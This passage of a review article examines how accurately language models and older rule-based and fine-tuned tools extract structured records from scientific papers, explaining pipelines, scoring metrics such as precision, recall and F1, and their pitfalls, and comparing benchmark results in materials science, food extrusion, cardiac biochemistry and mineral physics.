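# How reliably large language models extract structured data from specialised scientific papers

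## What structured extraction from scientific papers involves

Structured extraction means turning the findings that scientists publish as prose, tables and figures into database rows. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (Sundaram, Prusty and Batra, 2026) puts the materials science literature at roughly ten million publications and notes that handbooks and curated databases hold only a small fraction of its contents. Copying data by hand produces good databases, but it is slow. Experts spent many years filling PoLyInfo, a database of polymer properties. *A general-purpose material property data extraction pipeline from large polymer corpora* (Shetty, Rajan and colleagues, 2023) compares the 492,645 records PoLyInfo then held with the roughly 300,000 that its pipeline extracted from abstracts alone in 60 hours on one graphics processor. This comparison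 does not show how many of the 300,000 records are correct.

### One sentence and its record

*Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction tools on 200 papers, one of which contains the sentence "SrFBiS2 is a semiconductor with a direct bandgap of 0.8 eV". The bandgap is the energy, in electronvolts (eV), that an electron must gain before it can carry current through a solid. From this sentence, a tool should extract the material (SrFBiS2), the property (bandgap), the value (0.8) and the unit (eV), preferably with the sentence itself so that someone can check the entry.

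Each of those items is a *field*. A *record* is a set of fields that together state one finding; some papers call it a tuple. The *schema* defines in writing which fields a record must contain and what form each may take, for instance that the value must be a number. The choice of schema also determines which details are left out. For example, the record that Ning and colleagues made from this sentence has no field for the word "direct", which matters a good deal to anyone designing a laser, so the word appears only in the quoted source.

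Their hand-made records are an example of *reference data*, the records by human experts against which researchers score a model's output. People often call such data the gold standard, but experts make mistakes too. Two researchers read the 200 papers in parallel, examined every difference between their records and the tools' output, and occasionally had to correct their own. They ended with 220 bandgap records from 37 of the papers. Only 43 were as simple as the SrFBiS2 sentence, with one material and one value, each mentioned once. The table shows how quickly the difficulty increases.

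| Wording in the paper | Material | Value (eV) | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a direct bandgap of 0.8 eV" | SrFBiS2 | 0.8 | None |
| "a direct bandgap of about 1.13 eV" | H-MoSe2 | ~1.13 | Three other materials share the sentence |
| "zero bandgap materials" | T-MoSe2 | 0 | There is no numeral to find |
| "a gap of about 0.7 eV" | SmN (antiferromagnetic phase, optical absorption) | ~0.7 | The material's name is in an earlier sentence |

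For samarium nitride (SmN), the physicists wrote "about 0.7 eV", so entering 0.7 in the database would make the value more exact than they reported. Ning and colleagues count a missing "~" as an error. The physicists had also named the material and its magnetic phase earlier in the text, so a program that reads one sentence at a time can't link the number to either. Of the 220 records, 70 depended on another sentence, 28 had an approximate value, and 82 came from tables.

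Much of the meaning of a table cell lies outside the cell. In *ArticleMiner*, Jahin, Knoblock and Pujara (2026) give a schematic example from geochemistry, in which the row for sample BR-12 contains the entry "<0.5" under the column header "Au (ppm)". The header gives the element (gold) and the unit (parts per million). The entry means that any gold present was below the instrument's detection limit of 0.5 ppm, not that the sample contained 0.5 ppm or none. ArticleMiner, their extraction software, stores this entry as −0.5. It writes −99999 where a paper reports "below detection" without giving the limit, and leaves the cell blank where nobody measured. Without these codes, a geologist could not tell a sample with no detectable gold from one that nobody had analysed.

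Extraction involves working out what names and numbers refer to. Sundaram and colleagues point out that "lithium cobalt oxide", "LCO" and "LiCoO2" are the same compound. "Strength" may mean yield, ultimate or compressive strength. The review *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* (2026) gives the example of a bare "500", which could be a furnace temperature, a wavelength or a pressure.

### From PDF to database

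Nearly every project follows the same steps, whatever software it uses. A team first selects papers, usually by keyword search. Zhao and Cole (2022), in *A database of refractive indices and dielectric constants auto-generated using ChemDataExtractor*, gathered 388,461 papers by searching for the names of the two properties. Papers found this way still contain a great deal of irrelevant text. Polak and Morgan (2024), in *Extracting accurate materials data from research papers with conversational language models*, found only about one relevant sentence per hundred in papers that had passed a keyword search.

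The next step is to run a *parser*, software that converts a PDF into text and tables a model can read. Some publishers supply XML files, in which tags mark every heading, caption and table cell. A PDF generally lacks those tags, so the parser has to infer the reading order and the structure of each table. Jahin and colleagues report that Docling, a widely used parser, fails on some landscape-oriented tables, while Camelot, another parser, can corrupt merged headers, so they built ArticleMiner to combine the output of up to five parsers. Teams also remove reference lists and page numbers at this stage. Schilling-Wilhelmi, Ríos-García and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Insight*, warn that the files of some old articles include the end or the beginning of a neighbouring article, whose data could then be attributed to the wrong paper.

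The extraction step fills the fields from the cleaned text. Normalisation then gives each substance one name and each quantity one unit, so that values from different papers can share a column. ArticleMiner maps both "laser ablation icp-ms" and the misspelling "laipcms" to one label for the measuring technique, and multiplies weight per cent by 10,000 to get ppm. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction using the SciEx Framework* (Li, Sadekar and colleagues, 2025) describes similar software for papers on virus survival and water treatment, which converts Fahrenheit to Celsius and enters "null" where a paper lacks a required item. A person or program must also rejoin facts that belong together, such as an abbreviation from the introduction and the table row that uses it. Sundaram and colleagues rank this rejoining among the less developed parts of the process.

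Before export, programs can validate the records by checking that units are allowed, required fields are filled and numbers are physically plausible. ArticleMiner logs each rejected record with the reason for rejection. Such checks catch impossible values, such as a gold content of two million ppm, but miss a plausible value that belongs to a different sample, a limit that Jahin and colleagues acknowledge. The records that pass go into an ordinary database or a knowledge graph (a network whose nodes are substances, properties and values), ideally each with a link to its source paper.

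### Rules, taggers and prompts

Early tools for the extraction step relied on hand-written rules. The best known is ChemDataExtractor, one of several chemistry tools that appeared around 2015. Its users write patterns such as "The [property] of [chemical] is [value]", and the program scans for sentences that match. Zhao and Cole started from a template of more than 200 patterns and still had to extend it. The program could misread "The refractive index of silicon can be found in Table 6" as giving silicon a refractive index of 6, so they added a blacklist of words, such as "Table" and "Fig.", to exclude the numbers next to them.

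The resulting database contains 49,076 refractive indices and 60,804 dielectric constants, and a user can trace a rule-based record to the pattern that produced it. But rules can miss data when a sentence differs slightly from the pattern, and they transfer poorly to other fields. Sundaram and colleagues report that precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) fell from 90% to 66% when researchers applied rules tuned on organic materials to magnetic transition temperatures in inorganic chemistry and physics.

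Trained taggers, which learn from labelled examples, replaced the patterns. Most build on BERT, a 2018 language model that represents each word according to the sentence around it. Developers *fine-tune* such a model by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples labelled with the right answers. One fine-tuned model marks the names of materials, properties and values, and another model or a set of simple rules links those that belong together. Taggers work better if the model has already trained on text from the field. *Quantifying the advantage of domain-specific pre-training on named entity recognition tasks* (Trewartha, Walker and colleagues, 2022) compared four taggers on three materials datasets, and Sundaram and colleagues give the gain from such training as 1 to 12% over general-purpose BERT.

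The taggers needed expert labelling from the user. *A rule-free workflow for the automated generation of databases from scientific literature* (Gilligan, Cobelli and colleagues, 2023) describes BERT-PSIE, a tool built from three fine-tuned models. To extract bandgaps, the team trained one model on 404 labelled sentences to recognise relevant sentences, another on 4,000 to tag names and values, and a third on 300 to pair the names with the values. Shetty and colleagues had three experts label 750 abstracts in successive rounds, and the experts went back over earlier abstracts whenever the guidelines changed. Applying a tagger to a new field generally required more labelling and training.

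These models also processed little text at a time. BERT accepts at most 512 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and BERT-PSIE processes each sentence separately. Gilligan and colleagues expected BERT-PSIE to interpret "This critical temperature for Fe is 1,538 °C" as describing a magnetic transition, even if the previous sentence was about melting.

From about 2023, researchers turned to large language models of the kind behind ChatGPT. According to *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction*, the share of such methods in materials extraction research rose from 3% in 2021 to nearly half in 2025. The user gives the model a *prompt*, which contains instructions, the text to read and usually the schema. The prompt may also include *few-shot examples*, which are sample passages with their correct records. A prompt without examples is called "zero-shot". Prompting does not change the model's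 parameters. The prompt and the answer must together fit into the *context window*, the number of tokens the model can process at once, and splitting a long paper to fit risks separating a value from its material. Some models run only on their makers' servers. *Open-weight models*, which may be small or very large, have trained parameters that anyone can download and run locally.

*Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)* (Caufield, Hegde and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that generates prompts from a schema. The user defines classes of things and, for each class, its attributes and the values they may take. In the paper's kitchen example, where the class is an ingredient, SPIRES writes a prompt that lists two fields, food item and amount, and appends the text "garlic powder (2 tablespoons)". The model fills in both fields. Because an amount has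 parts of its own, SPIRES then sends "2 tablespoons" back with a new prompt built from the definition of a quantity. It repeats this for every nested level of the schema.

Finally, SPIRES looks up each name in public vocabularies and attaches the official identifier, a step called grounding. Language models do this badly from memory. Caufield and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for the identifiers of 100 random terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of gene functions. It gave an identifier for every term, but only 3 were correct. With SPIRES, 98 were correct. The look-up still depends on the model passing on the right name. In a similar test on disease terms, SPIRES with GPT-4-turbo got only 18 of 100 right, in part because the model shortened names such as "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" to "skin damage".

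SPIRES was also tested on a public set of 500 abstracts, where the task is to find which chemicals induce which diseases. The model was not fine-tuned, though the test's training set was used to improve SPIRES's list of names. With GPT-4, 69% of the relations it extracted were correct, but it found only 32% of those in the reference data. That put it just below the average of the 18 teams in the original contest, which had presumably trained on the examples provided. This is respectable for a method that needs no training examples, but far from good enough to fill a database unattended.

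ChatExtract, the method of Polak and Morgan, requires even less of the user, and its records have only three fields: material, value and unit. The program first prompts the model to say whether a sentence contains the property. If it does, the program combines the paper's title, the preceding sentence and the sentence itself into a short passage, and prompts the model for the three fields. If there are several values, the program follows up with yes-or-no questions that suggest the earlier answer may be wrong. On sentences about bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, precision with GPT-4 was about 91%.

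Polak and Morgan considered it rare for the material's name to fall outside that short passage. The review *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* objects that such tools miss a lot of data because the name is elsewhere. Ning and colleagues' counts for bandgaps favour the objection, if only because 82 of their 220 records came from tables.

General models are appealing because they take less effort to set up. Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues write that an extraction pipeline used to take months to develop and had to be redeveloped for each new use, whereas a team can now build a prototype in a two-day hackathon. They estimate that a zero-shot prompt takes minutes to try and needs no examples, a few-shot prompt takes hours and needs up to about ten examples, and fine-tuning takes days and needs hundreds to thousands. A team can change the schema by editing the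 prompt.

Gilligan and colleagues had considered the same models in early 2023 and decided against them, citing the hardware, the fees and above all hallucination, the output of data that are not in the paper. Their own tool only classifies words already in the paper, so it cannot invent a value, though it can pair one with the wrong compound. Caufield and colleagues found a mild case of hallucination. From a title about ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, the model extracted a finding about lisinopril, one of the drugs in that class. Other literature supports the statement, but it was not in the text. Ramos, Collison and White (2024) caution in *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* that small changes to a prompt's wording can also produce significantly different output.

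So experts still need to label some data, but less than before. Even someone who trains no model needs reference data to check whether the prompt works, and Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues advise keeping two sets, one for adjusting the prompt and one used only for the final test.

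## How extracted data are scored

Most published accuracy figures come from three counts, made by comparing the model's output with reference data: items the model extracted correctly (true positives), items it extracted wrongly (false positives) and items in the reference data that it failed to extract (false negatives, or misses). The formulas that use these counts are simple, so most of the difficulty is in deciding what to include in each count.

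### Precision, recall and F1

Teams usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of items in the reference data that the model extracted correctly. F1 combines the two into a single score.

precision = correct / (correct + false)

recall = correct / (correct + missed)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*ARETE* (Branco, Benedek and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that extracts the places where biologists have recorded a species. In a test on 50 annotated papers using GPT-3.5, the package extracted 110 records correctly and 10 falsely, and missed 34. Precision was therefore 110/120, or 0.917, and recall was 110/144, or 0.764, which gives an F1 of 0.833 by the third formula. GPT-3.5 is outdated, so these counts are useful for showing the arithmetic but not for judging current accuracy.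 Half of the ten false records came from misread characters in the PDFs, so the score describes the whole pipeline and not just the model.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If a tool extracts only one perfect record from a paper that contains ten, its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.1. The ordinary average would be 0.55, while F1 is 0.18.

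F1 also stays the same if someone swaps precision and recall. In a second test, with a fine-tuned model, Branco and colleagues counted 35 correct records, 1 false and 2 missed, which gives a precision of 0.972 and a recall of 0.946, but their table has the two the other way round. Readers can spot the mistake only because the paper also gives the counts.

Users seldom care equally about precision and recall. Sundaram and colleagues consider low precision arguably worse, because a wrong entry looks like any other until someone checks it, whereas low recall only makes the database smaller. However, someone who sees only the database can't tell what is missing either. Ning and colleagues suggest precision above 90% for a set of reliable examples, recall above 90% for a survey of everything known, and F1 above 90% for a database too large for people to check.

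"Accuracy" has different meanings in different papers. In most classification tasks it includes true negatives, the cases where the right answer was "nothing" and the model gave nothing. Nobody can count all the records that a paper does not contain, so Branco and colleagues mark true negatives "NA" and calculate accuracy from the other three counts, as 110/154, or 0.714. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) uses "accuracy" for the share of expected values that a model reported correctly, which is closer to recall.

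### When an answer counts as correct

Suppose a paper describes a survey of 412 nurses in public hospitals in Spain, and a model's record says "nurses, Spain, 412". Whether that record counts as correct depends on how strict the scoring is. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, tested five models on 52 papers from five sciences and scored every answer at three levels. Strict matching accepts only an exact match, although the judge is supposed to treat "USA" and "United States" as the same. Medium matching also accepts an answer that adds detail to the reference data. Lenient matching accepts an answer that leaves out detail as well, provided the core is right. A record passes only if every field in it passes. The table applies these rules to the invented survey.

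| Model's record | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurses in public hospitals, Spain, 412 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| nurses aged 25 to 60 in public hospitals, Spain, 412 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| nurses, Spain, 412 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| patients in public hospitals, Spain, 412 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Scores depend heavily on how strictly matches are judged. For records that link a study's population to its sample size, its location or both, the same outputs from the five models had an average F1 of 20.7% under strict matching, 42.7% under medium and 71.3% under lenient.

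Tan and colleagues reasonably conclude that many of the failures were near misses, but more than half of the rise came from the last step, which accepts answers that lack detail. The answer "nurses" is detailed enough for an index of studies by country, but not for a comparison of public and private hospitals. In materials science, the missing detail is often essential. A record that gave a bandgap for "SmN" without the magnetic phase would presumably pass a lenient match, whereas Ning and colleagues count it as a false positive.

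Looser matching helped much less with records that link variables to their units, statistical methods or effect sizes. F1 for these records rose only from 35.8% to 47.2%, so wording was evidently not the main problem. Tan and colleagues use the medium matching level for their main comparisons, so their figures are not directly comparable with strict scores from other papers.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 long or complicated documents, includes a scoring rule for each field in its schema. An identifier must match exactly, an amount of money may be off by, for example, 0.1%, and a name only has to match in meaning. This seems right, since a single rule would be too strict for some fields and too lenient for others.

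The geochemistry test of Jahin and colleagues scores errors more leniently. A number within 5% of the reference value gets full credit, and the credit falls steadily to zero as the error rises to 100%. If a paper reports 10 ppm of gold and the tool extracts 15, the tool still gets 0.53 of a point. It gets 0.3 even for making up a concentration when a sample's gold was below the detection limit. Partial credit for close values is an odd way to score software that copies numbers, because a 15 in place of a 10 has probably come from another row. It would make sense for an instrument that measures gold.

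Jahin and colleagues require every field of a record to match on their other three datasets. They do not compare those scores directly with the published results of InstrucTE, an earlier table extractor, because its scoring credited answers that shared as little as a quarter of their words with the reference.

### Fields, records and the records nobody matched

A team can score each field separately or each record as a whole. If ten records have three fields each and five of the thirty fields are wrong, the field-level score is 83%. If those five errors are in five different records, only 50% of the records are fully correct, but if they are all in two records, 80% are. A field-level score is therefore a poor guide to how many complete records a scientist could use.

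Before scoring any fields, the evaluator has to decide which extracted record to compare with which reference record. Tan and colleagues allow each record to match only one partner, so duplicate records don't raise a model's score. *MatExtractBench* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) pairs records by material name or identifier, not by how similar their values are. Jahin and colleagues also pair geochemical samples by name, but if fewer than 30% of the reference rows find a partner, their program uses row order and overlapping numbers instead. They acknowledge that this can make the extracted measurements look more accurate than they are, because the rows are then matched partly on those measurements.

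Field accuracy can hide missing data when a team scores only the extracted records that match a record in the reference data. If a paper reports 100 samples and a tool extracts 20 of them without error, its field accuracy is 100% even though it missed the other 80.

The geochemistry score of Jahin and colleagues has four parts. Using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, ArticleMiner scored 71.6 for information about the paper, 76.5 for numerical values, 68.5 for finding the samples and 90.6 for leaving the right fields empty, for a total of 76.0. The parts for numerical values and empty fields cover only matched rows, as Jahin and colleagues acknowledge, and together make up 55% of the total. Finding the samples makes up 15%. If the score for finding samples had been half as high and the other scores had stayed the same, the total would still have been about 71. Jahin and colleagues advise reading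 the parts separately.

If a model fails to find a record, He and colleagues count every filled field in that record as a miss, which closes this gap. But their benchmark's prompt names each material, so the scores show how well a model fills in a record for a known material, not whether it would have found that material unaided.

The calculation can also leave out extra records. Romanov and colleagues gave seven models 18 papers on how strongly calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. GPT-5.5 found 99.5% of the expected rows, but also returned 2.7 extra rows for each expected one. If these counted as false positives, precision for whole rows would be about 27%. Most researchers would find that too harsh, because the extra rows contained real data from the papers, although the data did not answer the question. Still, someone has to sort through them, and accuracy on the expected values does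 not reflect that work. Romanov and colleagues sensibly report the extra rows separately.

ExtractBench is an extreme example of how leaving out failures can raise a score. Ferguson and colleagues asked six models, all since superseded, to fill in schemas in JSON, a text format for nested data. Only 107 of the 210 attempts produced a machine-readable file that fitted the schema. In those files, 72.9% of the fields were right, but the figure drops to 4.6% when every field of an unusable file counts as a failure. The usable files came mostly from the easier documents, so better formatting alone would not have brought the rest up to 72.9%.

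### Pooling and averaging

The 4.6% figure is also misleading, because 84% of the fields scored came from seven financial filings with a schema of 369 fields, and no model produced a usable file for any of them. Without the filings, the figure is 28.0%.

*Pooling* means adding up the counts from all documents before calculating a single score. Tan and colleagues calculate a score for each paper and average the results, so that a few papers full of data do not dominate, whereas He and colleagues pool their counts. The two methods can give very different scores. If a tool finds 90 of the 100 records in one paper and neither of the 2 records in another, pooled recall is 88% and average recall is 45%.

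Something like this seems to have happened with the glass-composition papers that Jahin and colleagues used. The pooled F1 for ArticleMiner with Sonnet 4.6 was 79.3%, but the average per paper was 66.5%. The tool had extracted nothing from 32 of the 111 papers. The researchers' records of which runs produced the per-paper figures are incomplete, so part of the gap may have another cause. The pooled score is more useful for judging how much of the data a finished database will contain, while the per-paper average is more useful to someone about to run the tool on one more paper.

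Averaging can also produce an F1 lower than both precision and recall, which looks like a mistake. In one of the tests by Tan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 50.1% precision, 48.6% recall and 44.7% F1. For a single paper, F1 always lies between precision and recall, but these figures are averages over many papers. Papers with high precision and very low recall, or the reverse, pull the average F1 down.

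Many test sets are also small. On nine drug-discovery papers, ArticleMiner's average F1 was 36.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.8% to 66.6%, which is consistent with either a nearly useless tool or a fairly good one. Scores can also vary between runs. In the study by Romanov and colleagues, the model Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% in one run and between 78.4% and 80.2% in the other four. A team that ran it once, or reported the best of five runs, could have published a figure about 15 points above its usual score.

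### Wrong values and empty fields

If a paper gives a bandgap of 0.8 eV and the model extracts 1.8 eV, the database has gained a wrong value and still lacks the right one. He et al. therefore count this error as both a false positive and a miss. An evaluator who counts it only once will report a higher score. The table shows the effect for an invented paper with ten values, of which the model extracts seven correctly, gets two wrong and leaves one blank.

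| A wrong value counts as | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false positive and a miss | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| A false positive only | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| A miss only | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The first row is the right one for a database. As a simple check, the correct items and the misses should add up to the number of items in the reference data. Ning and colleagues label a wrong value only as a false positive, but they calculate recall over all 220 reference records, which has the same effect as counting the value as both a false positive and a miss.

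Empty fields are harder to score because a blank can mean several things. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between a field that holds a value, one that holds an explicit "null", meaning there is nothing to report, and one that is absent from the output. They record an omission if the reference data contain a value and the field is absent from the output, and a hallucination if the reference says null and the model supplies a value. The distinction is useful because omissions lose information, while hallucinations add false information. But "hallucination" is too broad a label, since the value may be in the paper but belong to another field, which makes it a mislabelling, or the annotator may have overlooked it.

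He and colleagues distinguish zero from a blank in their records of nanozymes, materials that act like enzymes. Each record has a field for each of 11 chemical elements. A 1 means that the element is present, a 0 means that the paper gives evidence of its absence, and null means that the paper does not settle the matter. If a paper never mentions sulphur, for example, the sulphur field is null rather than 0.

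The prompt, however, required the models to answer 0 or 1 for every element and never null. A model that follows this instruction produces a false positive wherever the reference value is null. The prompt therefore caused some of the errors counted against the models in the nanozyme scores.

When a field is empty in both the reference and the output, He and colleagues leave it out of F1. If these fields counted as correct, a tool could score well by extracting very little, particularly with a wide schema. For example, the geochemistry schema of Jahin and colleagues has 209 columns, most of which will be blank for any one sample. A matched row with no extracted values would get credit for every column that should be blank.

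A whole paper can also lack the data being sought, in which case a tool should extract nothing. Of the 200 papers that Ning and colleagues used, 163 contained no bandgap. They measured the share of these from which a tool extracted nothing and called it "Null-Precision" (statisticians call it specificity). Nine of the twelve tool variants scored between 94% and 100%. The three that used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from 2023, scored between 58% and 67%.

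A tool can score well on the share of irrelevant papers from which it extracts nothing simply by extracting very little from any paper. ChemDataExtractor scored 100%, but it correctly extracted only 20 of the 220 records in the papers that did have data. The measure is most useful alongside recall, for deciding whether a tool can sort relevant papers from irrelevant ones before people read them. Even a good score leaves a lot of false data in a large project, since a tool that scores 97% would extract some from 3,000 of every 100,000 irrelevant papers.

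### Errors in the scoring itself

Scoring requires a person or program to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing. Simple text comparison does this badly. Branco and colleagues compare place names by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other. By that measure, "Leon" and "Lyon" are nearly identical, and "USA" and "United States" are far apart.

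Many teams now use another language model to score extracted data. Tan and colleagues did this and checked the scoring model against human labels. Two people with graduate training in computational linguistics labelled 100 pairs of extracted and reference records as exact, too detailed, not detailed enough or no match, without seeing the model's labels or each other's. They agreed on 93% of the pairs, and the model's label matched theirs in 85% of the pairs they agreed on.

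Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. With four equally common labels, chance gives about 25% agreement, so 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of (85 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 0.80. Kappa for the two people was 0.906.

The judge differed from the agreed human verdict in about one in seven pairs. That is accurate enough to establish a rise from 20.7% to 71.3%, but not to rank two models a couple of points apart. The error rate across the whole benchmark could be higher or lower, because the sample contained equal numbers of the four verdicts and the full set of outputs may not. The effect on the scores also depends on which verdicts the judge confuses. Mistaking "not detailed enough" for "exact" changes the strict score but not the lenient one, whereas a false "no match" lowers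 all three scores.

The reference data are the other source of error. Romanov and colleagues took theirs from a 2006 review by Niederer and colleagues. Nearly all of the models disagreed with the review in the same places, and the models turned out to be right. The review had used the wrong factor to convert between two ways of stating how strongly calcium binds. It also listed 25 °C for an experiment done at room temperature and matched some magnesium concentrations to the wrong measurements. Romanov's team corrected the data and scored the models against the new version.

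This is a good way to improve a dataset, but it tends to inflate the models' scores. An expert's mistake is found only if the models disagree with it, so a mistake that the models share is counted as a correct answer. The same applies to the corrections that Ning and colleagues made to their own records.

Drafting the reference data with a model also risks leaving values out. He et al. had DeepSeek-R1 propose records, which experts then checked field by field against the papers. People who check a draft notice wrong entries more readily than missing ones. If the draft and the experts both missed a value, a model that finds it will have it scored as a false positive. Several of the fifteen models tested were also from the DeepSeek family and might miss the same values as the draft.

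Even careful human annotation has limits. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the first author alone annotated all 52 papers, following a written codebook and checking every record a second time. They acknowledge that fatigue and personal habits may have affected the annotations, and that the absolute scores need more caution than the comparisons between models. For ExtractBench, three annotators spent 67.9 hours on 35 documents, but Ferguson and colleagues do not report any measure of agreement between annotators, so readers cannot tell how high a perfect extractor would score.

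## How accurate general models are in different sciences

Published accuracy scores for general language models range from about 15% to more than 95%. Four studies, on semiconductors, food processing, heart muscle and minerals, account for most of that range. The studies also differed in their models, papers, prompts and scoring rules, so their scores do not show that models extract data well from papers on minerals and badly from papers on food.

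### Older models on randomly chosen papers

In December 2025, Ning and colleagues published some of the lowest scores. They drew 200 papers at random from 93,391 materials science preprints posted since 2000, without first checking whether the papers reported bandgaps. Only 37 did, and these contained 220 records in total.

They tested two older tools, ChemDataExtractor and BERT-PSIE, and three that use large language models: ChatExtract, LangChain and Kimi. LangChain, a programming framework, cuts a paper into chunks, searches for the ten that best match a query and passes only those to the model, a technique called *retrieval*. Kimi is an online chatbot, and they uploaded each PDF to it by hand. Because ChatExtract and LangChain can run with different models, the tests included three open-weight ones: Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (13B), Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives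 seven of the twelve combinations.

| Tool | Language model | Records extracted | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDataExtractor | None | 47 | 20 | 43% | 9% |
| BERT-PSIE | Fine-tuned BERT | 54 | 21 | 39% | 10% |
| ChatExtract | Llama 2 13B | 424 | 29 | 7% | 13% |
| ChatExtract | Llama 3.1 70B | 52 | 25 | 48% | 11% |
| ChatExtract | Qwen2.5 14B | 99 | 43 | 43% | 20% |
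| LangChain (most precise variant) | Llama 3.1 70B | 51 | 27 | 53% | 12% |
| Kimi | Kimi k1.5 | 153 | 41 | 27% | 19% |

Excluding the Llama 2 variants, the tools based on large language models had a precision of 27 to 53% and a recall of at most 20%. ChatExtract with Qwen2.5 had the highest F1 (27%), but it correctly extracted only one bandgap in five. The differences between the better tools are too small to rank them. The top precision of 53% has an error margin of 12 percentage points, which Ning and colleagues estimated by splitting the papers into four groups of 50.

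Even for the 43 simplest records, those with one material and one value in the same sentence, none of the tools extracted more than a quarter correctly. They usually extracted something from these sentences but got the material or the value wrong.

These figures are weak evidence of what a current model can do. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024 and were already old when the paper appeared. Ning and colleagues also did little to adapt the tools to the papers, and they acknowledge that better results may be possible. Polak and Morgan got 91% precision with ChatExtract using GPT-4 to extract a different property, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the weaker models.

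### Correct answers in the wrong format

In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Supplementing a Food Extrusion Dataset*, Bölücü, Pennells and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 150 papers about food extrusion. This process pushes ingredients through a heated barrel and a shaped die to make products such as snacks and breakfast cereal. Pennells, who has a background in food engineering, had already compiled the reference data by hand. Each paper had one row with 16 fields, from the name of the extruder's manufacturer to the variables the researchers measured. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference wording exactly.

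OpenAI's GPT-4o had an F1 of 14.4% when the prompt contained only instructions and 28.9% when it also included one worked example. A program chose the example from 84 other papers by picking the one with the most similar vocabulary. All nine models improved with an example. They scored between 10% and 15% without one and between 19% and 31% with one, so even the lowest score with an example was higher than the best score without.

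Most of the gain from giving the model an example seems to have come from formatting. For the dimensions of one die, a model answered "slit viscometer die (2 × 20 × 100 mm)" without an example and "2;20;100" with one. Both answers contained the right dimensions, but only the second matched the reference.

In an extreme case, the F1 of Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, rose from 0% to 90% for the screw type field when the prompt included an example. The model could presumably identify the screw type without the example, but answers such as "co-rotating twin-screw" did not match the reference value "Twin". The dataset also leaves out studies that focus on single-screw extruders, so the example would nearly always have contained the right answer for the model to copy.

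Pennells then read the data extracted from 20 papers and judged its content instead of its wording. Pennells found 51.6% of the fields fully acceptable without an example and 54.1% with one. Bölücü and colleagues compare these figures with Claude v1's F1 scores on all 150 papers, which were 10.6% without an example and 29.9% with one. The example raised F1 by 19 points, but it raised the share of fields the expert rated fully acceptable by less than 3 points.

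Even so, nearly half of the fields were wrong or incomplete. In their discussion, Bölücü and colleagues put the share of correct data at about 75%, which presumably includes partly correct answers. The models did best on short answers with few possible values. Given an example, Claude v1 had an F1 of 75% for the manufacturer's country and only 4% for the response variables, the quantities that describe how the extruder behaved during a trial. It scored zero on a field that lists laboratory methods, partly because exact matching gives no credit for part of a list. In one case, at least four of the six methods the model listed were also in the reference.

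### Recent models on selected papers

Romanov and colleagues gave their models much more help. All 18 papers came from the reference list of an expert review, so each contained data on how calcium binds to troponin C, a protein that helps trigger heart muscle contraction. An expert wrote a detailed prompt explaining what to look for and how to organise it. The team pasted this prompt into the web versions of seven models, attached one paper at a time and repeated every extraction five times.

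The reference data covered 39 sets of experimental conditions. For each, a model had to report the species, temperature, troponin preparation, measuring method, magnesium concentration and two forms of the affinity constant, which measures how strongly the calcium binds. GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of the expected values right, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%. The other four models, all Chinese, averaged 86.4%.

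The models copied numbers almost perfectly. Across all seven, they got the two affinity constants right in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but the troponin preparation right in only 80.7%. The preparation is the form in which experimenters studied the protein, such as on its own or inside a muscle fibre. A correct constant with the wrong preparation could mislead anyone who uses it in a heart simulation.

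The 99% figures may cover only the rows that a model found. Romanov and colleagues also report lower averages for the same two constants, 97.1% for the three leading models and 93.0% for the other four, and do not explain the discrepancy. GPT-5.5 scored 99.5% for the constants, exactly the share of expected rows that it found. This would make sense if the model hardly ever miscopied a number and lost values only by missing rows.

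Some papers were much harder than others, and not always for the same models. On one paper from 1987, Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%. On another from the same year, Gemini scored 17.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The hardest papers reported the same affinity by two different methods, or listed constants in their tables that contradicted the text. Two were available only as scanned images, and text recognition garbled their exponents. Results also varied between runs. The models got 76.4% of the values right in all five runs, 4.4% wrong in all five, and the rest right in only some.

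In *LitCurate*, Shakya, Samuels and colleagues (2026) tested a larger and less hand-picked set of papers. LitCurate is software that finds and screens papers and extracts their data. The team used it to collect equations of state for minerals found deep in the Earth's mantle. These equations describe how much a mineral shrinks under pressure. Each record gives the mineral phase, its composition, the type of equation and up to three numbers: the volume at zero pressure, the bulk modulus and the rate at which the modulus rises with pressure.

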